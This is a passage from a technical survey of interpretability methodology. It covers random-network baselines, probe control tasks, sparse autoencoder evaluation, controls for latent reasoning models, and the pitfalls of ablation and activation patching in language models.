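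The correlations could be chance results, as in the salmon study. With 12 layers and, say, ten components per layer, there are 120 tests, and noise alone would put about six p-values below 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove the probe's success, however, because the information it uses is real. A random network gives the word "terrible" a meaningless vector, but roughly the same one every time. Averaging the vectors over a text therefore preserves information about its word counts, which are enough to classify most reviews, as the bag-of-words models in the earlier experiments on recurrent networks showed.

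Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, even a network with random weights passes on information about its input. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what a network has learned.

### A test against randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues propose to use random networks as the baseline. The researcher first picks a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. Call this $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then randomises the weights $B$ times, repeats the whole analysis on each random network, and counts how often the result is at least as good:

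$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Suppose a probe on the trained network scores 80%, and probes on 3 of 20 random networks score at least as high. Then $\hat{p} = 4/21$, or about 0.19, and the finding fails at the usual threshold of 0.05. It still fails if only one random network does as well, because $\hat{p}$ is then 0.095. With 20 random networks, the finding passes only if the trained network's probe outscores all of theirs, which gives $\hat{p} = 1/21$, or about 0.048.

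Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT with 20 random networks. For sentiment, on 1,000 texts, every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a single random network that scores well by chance is enough to make the difference non-significant. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers.

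The test also has its own multiple-comparisons problem. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one takes fewer, because it is a single test. It also accounts for the selection of the best layer, since that layer is selected in the same way in every network.

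Méloux and colleagues call this kind of test "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so a stronger result in the trained network shows only that training contributed something to the pattern. If training taught BERT to separate film reviews from airline complaints, a sentiment probe that had learned to detect topic instead of sentiment would still pass.

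### Random labels for probes

An older control randomises the labels and leaves the network alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were worried that a flexible probe could learn a task by itself, whatever the representation contained. They studied ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, with probes for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

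| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real tags, but the random tags show how much the neural network probe can memorise. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but it was more selective there, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making word identity easier to read.

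That explanation points to a weakness in the control. A random tag is a fixed function of the word, so any representation that preserves word identity also contains the tag, and a probe's accuracy on random tags is not due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that prompts the model instead of training a classifier on its activations. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table.

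Control tasks are still standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This seems too generous, because high selectivity helps rule out memorisation by the probe but doesn't show whether the model learned the property or uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the labels of SAE features score as well for random networks as for trained ones. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised copies of each. One copy had the weights from before training. Another had each weight matrix refilled with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third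 kept the trained vectors for the input tokens and randomised everything else. They also ran the trained model on noise, drawing a new random vector each time a token appeared.

For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise inputs were near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The contrast with the noise inputs suggests that much of the structure comes from the text. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

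$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that a random MLP may even make its inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect explains the language model results.

Defenders of SAEs gave a more specific reply in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter pointed out that random networks still have features that respond to a single token, and that these are the easiest to label. Others recalled that Anthropic had tried the same control on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version also had single-token features, but the researchers could make little sense of its other features.

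Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, while in the randomised models most features remained tied to one or a few tokens. They also don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The reply defends SAEs, but it doesn't justify relying on the score. If an untrained network can get the same average score, a high average is no evidence that training produced the features.

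Random networks don't always reproduce a finding. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features in the raw coordinates of three language models. With random weights, none of 175 candidates reached the required score in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. Average scores were still 0.60 to 0.68, above the chance level of 0.50. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input vectors that survive random layers. The control is useful, but it used only one random network per model, so the smallest possible p-value from Méloux and colleagues' formula would be one half.

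### Random dictionaries

Another way to test an SAE is to leave the language model intact and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues did this with activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, in addition to the experiments on artificial data described in the previous section. In one baseline, they froze the feature directions at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. In another, they froze the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let each feature direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

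These baselines scored close to normal SAEs on the usual measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a known concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others. But the closest matches come largely from the soft-frozen version, whose directions can still change substantially during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully frozen directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one, and did clearly worse at editing.

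The result for known concepts is harder to dismiss. Even fully frozen directions matched the normal SAE at one setting, with both scoring 0.70. The test picks whichever of the 73,728 features in Gemma's SAE best separates the examples. As Korznikov and colleagues say, some features in a dictionary that large will correlate with any concept by chance, which is the same problem as in the salmon study. They present their results as a criticism of the measures, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

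Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used test suite for SAEs. Chanin checked whether scores stay stable when the same SAE is retested, agree with known features in artificial data, and separate SAEs at different stages of training. Two measures failed several of these checks, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them.

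Researchers can also commit in advance to how they will interpret a comparison with a random baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) set a rule for comparing its SAE with a random dictionary on 16 measurements. The paper would keep its title if the SAE did significantly better on at least 12. If the difference between them was within noise on at least eight, the paper would attribute the result to sparsity and the weighting of rare features. However, the two dictionaries were imperfectly matched. They had nearly the same average number of active features (about 123 and 128), but the random one had a median of only 50.

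### Controls that match everything else

A random network lacks everything that training produces, including the proposed mechanism, whereas a matched control lacks only the factor that the researcher credits. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of people's brain responses to language, uses both. It uses models with random weights to test whether training improves the prediction of those responses at all. Its main comparison is between models trained the same way on either simple stories or computer code, which isolates the effect of the training text's content.

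Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, used matched controls to test claims about latent reasoning models. An ordinary reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its internal state back in as the next input:

$$h_t = F(\text{prompt}, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here $F$ is the transformer, $h_t$ is a "latent thought", and $g$ either copies $h_t$ or applies a learned transformation to it. This recurrence supposedly does the reasoning. After six such steps, the model answers in words. One such model, Coconut, learns through a curriculum that gradually replaces written steps with latent ones. Another, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts.

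Earlier researchers had reported two patterns. On puzzles where the model must follow links through a graph, Coconut seemed to carry out a breadth-first search, which explores all the nodes one link away before those two links away. Researchers interrupted it after a few thoughts and measured the probability it gave each node as the next word. The probability was spread over several candidates after early thoughts and became concentrated on nodes that led to the target after later ones. On arithmetic problems, CODI seemed to use its thoughts as a scratchpad, because the logit lens often decoded them into the correct intermediate results.

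Aswal and colleagues trained all their main models from GPT-2. Their control for recurrence, Pause-as-Thought, keeps Coconut's format and curriculum but replaces the fed-back states with fixed learned tokens. Their control for the curriculum keeps Coconut's recurrence but is trained on examples from other stages 30% of the time. They also included plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

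Pause-as-Thought has no recurrence, yet it showed the search pattern just as well as Coconut did. Coconut with the altered curriculum had recurrence but showed the reverse pattern, with probability on the right nodes falling as the search went deeper. The pattern therefore depends on the curriculum and doesn't require recurrence. Neither plain GPT-2 nor the written-reasoning model showed it, so a study with only those two controls would have seemed to confirm the original claim.

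The evidence for a scratchpad also failed to distinguish CODI from the other models. Pause-as-Thought's thoughts decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. CODI's regular alternation between results and other tokens also appeared, to varying degrees, in Coconut and in the model that had learned only written reasoning. In every model, the match between a thought's position and the corresponding step of the solution fell sharply after the first few steps.

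### Accuracy without the thoughts

A pattern that also appears in controls could still matter to the model that has it, so Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts when testing the models:

| Model | Graphs | Graphs, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
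| Pause-as-Thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On graphs, where Coconut appears to search, removing the thoughts lowered its score by one question in 500. On arithmetic, it lost most of its accuracy. Part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, since the final stage of Coconut's training always includes thoughts. The model with the altered curriculum was still trained on other formats, and it did better without thoughts. Its accuracy was close to the 41.9% of the model that writes its reasoning out, and it may have gone back to writing out its reasoning too.

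Pause-as-Thought's small loss on arithmetic may not show that format matters little, because the pattern reversed when Aswal and colleagues repeated the study with Llama 3.2 1B. In that model, Pause-as-Thought fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, while Coconut fell slightly less, from 33.2% to 12.1%.

Removing a whole thought is also a crude intervention, so they looked for the part of each thought that affects the answer. For every thought, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's error. They then found the smallest set of directions that captured 95% of these gradients across many problems. In Coconut, this took about 12 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for graphs and 127 for arithmetic. In CODI, it took 33 for graphs and 36 for arithmetic.

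Erasing these directions lowered every model's accuracy on arithmetic, while erasing equally many random directions did almost nothing. On graphs, erasing them had no effect, but amplifying them strongly changed the answers of Coconut and Pause-as-Thought more often than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. The erasures are good evidence for this on arithmetic, but the amplifications are weaker evidence because they multiplied parts of the state by up to 100. A model that reacts to such an extreme state may not normally rely on those directions.

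The small number of directions is also weak evidence about recurrence by the study's own standard, because Pause-as-Thought needed about 16 for graphs and 142 for arithmetic, much like Coconut. Fernando and Guitchounts found a similar bottleneck in ordinary language models reading Wikipedia.

Aswal and colleagues also report that influential thoughts changed more from step to step than uninfluential ones, which barely changed. This held for GPT-2 but not consistently for Llama, so movement through activation space isn't yet a reliable sign of influence. All the models are small, and larger ones might give different results.

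### Choosing and testing on the same data

A study with this many models, tasks and interventions makes many comparisons of its own. Aswal and colleagues adjusted for them with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

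and accepts the first $k$. Suppose ten tests give 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and seven values above 0.05. The third value is below $3/10 \times 0.05 = 0.015$, so the procedure accepts three findings. Bonferroni would require 0.005 and accept only one.

Such corrections work only if the researcher counts every test, including those done just by glancing at a plot. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first. They then test a pattern on the same data in which they noticed it, a mistake known as double dipping.

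A coordinate chosen for its correlation with sentiment can look meaningful even when it contains only noise. If a layer has 768 coordinates of independent noise and a researcher compares each one with the sentiment of 300 reviews, the best will typically have a correlation of about 0.19 and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0009. A plot of that coordinate for the same reviews will show the positive and negative ones visibly shifted apart. On 300 new reviews, its expected correlation is zero. The original reviews cannot confirm the pattern because the researcher chose the coordinate that fit them best, including their chance patterns.

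Selection can even create an effect that seems to have a plausible explanation. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, researchers find no overall change in the activity of a group of neurons after a treatment. They then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance and would have moved back toward their average activity without treatment.

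Feature labels have the same weakness. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scored descriptions of individual weights on the text used to write them and again on new text. Descriptions that had fit the original text by chance scored closer to a random guess on the new text. Scores fell more for ordinary models than for models trained to have few non-zero weights, so the new text widened the gap between them and strengthened the paper's main finding.

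## How can interventions show what a component does?

Controls such as random networks and fresh data can show that training produced a pattern, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses the pattern by changing an activation during a forward pass and measuring the effect on the output.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. If an attention head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every input, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes only the variation between inputs. Resampled ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another, randomly chosen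 input.

Activation patching also inserts an activation from another input, but the researcher chooses one that differs in a particular respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations represent several facts, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablation may destroy all of them. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language. The result therefore concerns only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss one that signals that the answer is a country.

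In steering, researchers add a vector to the state instead of replacing anything:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Often $v$ is the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as requests the model refuses and requests it answers. The experimenter chooses the strength $\alpha$. A large enough $\alpha$ will disturb the output whatever the direction, so the effect of $v$ should be compared with that of random vectors of the same length. Steering along a direction may also not reliably change behaviour even when a probe accurately reads a concept along it, as Tan and colleagues found in work cited by Joshi and colleagues.

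### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt could be "The Colosseum is in". A common measure is the logit difference, here the model's raw score (logit) for "Paris" minus its logit for "Rome".

Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether "Paris" comes back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

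$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.2 after patching, the effect is $(2.2 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.8$. Patching the activation is sufficient to restore 80% of the logit difference lost to corruption.

Noising tests whether an activation was necessary by replacing it in the clean run with the activation from the corrupted run and checking whether "Paris" disappears. A logit difference of 2.2 would now indicate a weak effect, because the patch would have removed only 0.8 of the 4.0 points between the runs, or 20%.

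The two tests can disagree about the same component. Suppose that component C drives the output and reads from A and B:

| Wiring | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No recovery | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | Behaviour recovers | No damage |

A researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss A in one of these networks. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers contain both kinds of wiring, for example when one head depends on an earlier one or a backup head duplicates another.

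Denoising can also make one late component seem solely responsible for a behaviour. In another example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the researchers recorded that output after the head had copied "Nobel". Noising shows that the head is also necessary.

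### The choice of corruption and score

Meng and colleagues (2022) corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak was no longer noticeable.

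Part of the peak also came from patching several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues had done. With noise, the joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on the number of layers patched.

Zhang and Nanda examined why adding noise gives different results from swapping names. They used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The heads that copy the answer normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John", so the noise had disrupted how these heads work as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that guide the copying heads brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04 after swapping names, but only to 0.49 after adding noise.

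The measured effect of a patch also depends on the score used. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, the logit differences of 3.0, −1.0 and 2.2 would correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 90% for "Paris", and the patch's effect would be 0.92 instead of 0.8. Probability also makes it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. After the names were swapped, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Measuring probability revealed only one of the two known harmful heads, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

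Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words and measuring logit differences. The result still depends on which words are swapped. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the heads that copy the answer, while corrupting the two names in the opening clause revealed them with almost every method, so it makes sense to try several corruptions before concluding that a component plays no part.

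### States the model never produces

Even when both prompts are ordinary text, patching part of a state can create a combination that no input would produce. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the horizontal coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the vertical one from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods push real models' states away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of averages, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace.

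This does no harm if the unusual part of the state doesn't change what later layers compute. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which the unusual state gives a misleading result. The network outputs "class A" whenever any of its three hidden units is active. Class A has the states $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to the first B state gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the network outputs "class A".

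It does so through its third hidden unit, whose activity is

$$\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

This value is zero for all four natural states and 0.5 for the steered one. The network never uses this unit to recognise class A, so the successful steering shows nothing about how it normally recognises that class.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered state to the nearest mixture of class A states. The third unit becomes inactive and the network stops outputting A, which they take to confirm that the unnatural state caused the effect. The check is less decisive than it seems, because no input produces the nearest mixture, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, either. The network also does not classify this mixture as A, even though it is the average of the two A states.

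Grant and colleagues propose training learned interventions with an added penalty that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, they compared ordinary DAS-style training, which rewards only the intended answer, with training on the penalty alone. Both gave the intended answer more than 99% of the time, but the distance between patched and natural states was 0.032 with ordinary training and 0.007 with the penalty alone. The directions trained on the penalty alone also transferred better to classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that the intervention avoids hidden pathways. A more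 direct safeguard is to look for units that become active only after the intervention.

### Later layers that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

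In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers normally lower the favoured answer's logit, and they lowered it less after an ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An earlier study suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

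Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

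Some of this comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing its final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. Then $\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has compensated for the head. On average, this rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

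Another part comes from neurons that cancel earlier contributions. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes $S$ the most, or holding $S$ fixed during the ablation. Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect also reveals compensation. Because other components can compensate, a small drop in performance after an ablation, such as Coconut's on graph puzzles without its latent thoughts, is weak evidence that the component did nothing in the intact model.

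### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a whole layer is coarse, so researchers also patch along a single direction $v$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the state alone:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Researchers often find the direction $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains $v$ until patching along it produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along such a direction can produce the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

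Two units are enough to show how. Unit 1 is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is 0 on both inputs, and the output equals its activity. The states are therefore $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$, and replacing one with the other leaves the output at 0. Now patch from A into B along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

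The output rises to 1. The direction is sensitive to the input through unit 1 and influences the output through unit 2, but no single unit in the unpatched network does both.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case of the illusion in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They patched an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, aiming to make the model favour the wrong name. Patching the layer's whole activation increased the logit difference by 8%, the opposite of the intended effect, but patching a DAS direction in the same activation reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The illusion has many dimensions in which to arise in such a layer, because the output weights map 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 have no effect on the output. A DAS direction in the residual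 stream kept most of its effect in the same test (127.5%, down from 140.7%), and further experiments supported it as a faithful representation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects faithful directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal passes through the third unit, so when the input is 1, patching in that unit's value from an input of 5 gives the correct output of 5. But removing the part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives only 1.8.

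That result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues' test patches the subspace that the vector spans, which means scaling the vector to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Rescaling therefore makes the illusory effect smaller, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make it larger. The toy network doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because its illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes the rescaled test. The network has a single output, so only one direction remains after removing those that don't affect the output. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, so the test can be more informative there.

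Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The remaining disagreement is about interpretation, because Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as discoveries about a network's latent causal structure. That is reasonable for a claim about what the network can be made to do, but a claim about how it normally computes requires a pathway that is active without the patch.

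### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the two-unit example, part of the state had an effect but the whole state had none, which was a warning sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turned this comparison into a general check. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two states and $w$ the gradient of the logit difference. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, and the effects of perpendicular directions add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of the whole state. In the example, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes +1 and the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes −1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect.

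For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° between the average change of state and the direction the output reads, at the last state before the output. At that angle, the formula allows one direction to have 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

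The usual DAS training rewards ever larger effects, and across fourteen models it found directions with median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the whole-state effect, the directions' effects differed from it by a median of 3.0%. Most of the excess therefore came from the usual objective.

In tests inside six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of task, layer and part of the sentence. In one film review, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 produced about 10% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching only the direction DAS learned produced 86%. The direction's effect fell to 9% when the attention patterns were held at their original values, so it had worked mostly by changing how much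 later layers attended to the verb.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state at the same place, treating any effect beyond that as a product of training, and repeating the original patch with attention held fixed. These checks test the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right. In the toy network from the earlier dispute, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass.

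### Finding a fact and editing it

Even if patching shows where a model stores a fact, editing the weights there may not be the best way to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that patching results from noise-corrupted prompts gave no insight into which MLP layer would be best to edit when replacing a stored fact with a new one. They also tested variants of the task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Patching results were related to editing success for one variant, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

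As a possible explanation, Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction of an MLP is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, a simple weight change that researchers use to rewrite facts. Such an edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results fit this account. At 4,300 of the places they tested, patching along a learned direction changed the output, but patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched a second part of the sentence. Most of these output changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input.

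The unreliable peak that Zhang and Nanda found may also have contributed, since it would make patching a poor guide to where to edit. But the two experiments would differ even with perfect measurements, because patching tests which activations carry the fact in an ordinary run, while editing tests where new weights can override it. A successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, and many layers may be able to do that.

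### From a causal effect to a role

Even a valid intervention leaves open what the component does. For example, silencing the zebra finches' song region would have stopped the song whether the region generated it or only supplied a steady input that downstream circuits need to function. The song returned after permanent damage, which fits the second explanation because those circuits could adjust to losing a steady input.

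An ablated language model is like the silenced bird, because its weights stay the same and it has no time to adjust. Removing the component and training the model a little further would be closest to the lesion. If the model then recovered, however, the result would be ambiguous, because other components might have learned to do what the removed one did.

It is usually easier to find inputs on which the possible roles predict different results. Suppose that ablating an attention head makes a model less likely to complete "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The head might carry the identity of the landmark to the last token, it might carry the request for a city instead of a country, or it might only signal that a place name comes next. All three roles predict the result of the ablation. But they make different predictions if the researcher keeps this prompt and replaces only the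 head's output with its output from another one:

| Prompt that supplies the head's output | Head carries the landmark | Head carries "city" or "country" | Head signals a place name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in the city of" | "Paris" rises | No change | No change |
| "The Colosseum is in the country of" | No change | "Italy" rises | No change |
| "The Louvre is in the country of" | "Paris" rises | "Italy" rises | No change |

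The same reasoning gives predictions about later layers. If the head carries the landmark, the first patch should change the reading of a probe after the head from "Colosseum" to "Louvre", but not the reading of a probe for "city" or "country". Replacing the head's output on "Nobel Peace" with its output from another text without a landmark should not change the model's prediction of "Prize". The predictions of no change matter as much as the others, because an intervention that simply damaged the model would probably change all of these results.

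A lack of change can also mean another head carries the same information. The researcher can check this by patching the suspected duplicates at the same time.

If the head does carry the landmark, its effect could still reach the output in more than one way. A later component might read the head's output and produce "Rome" from it. Or the head might raise the score for "Rome" directly, while the later component only adjusts the strength of that signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, because it changes everything downstream. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. If the researcher patches only the direct path from the head to the output, the score for "Rome" should fall if the head raises it directly and stay the same if the later component produces it.

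## How is a circuit found and tested?

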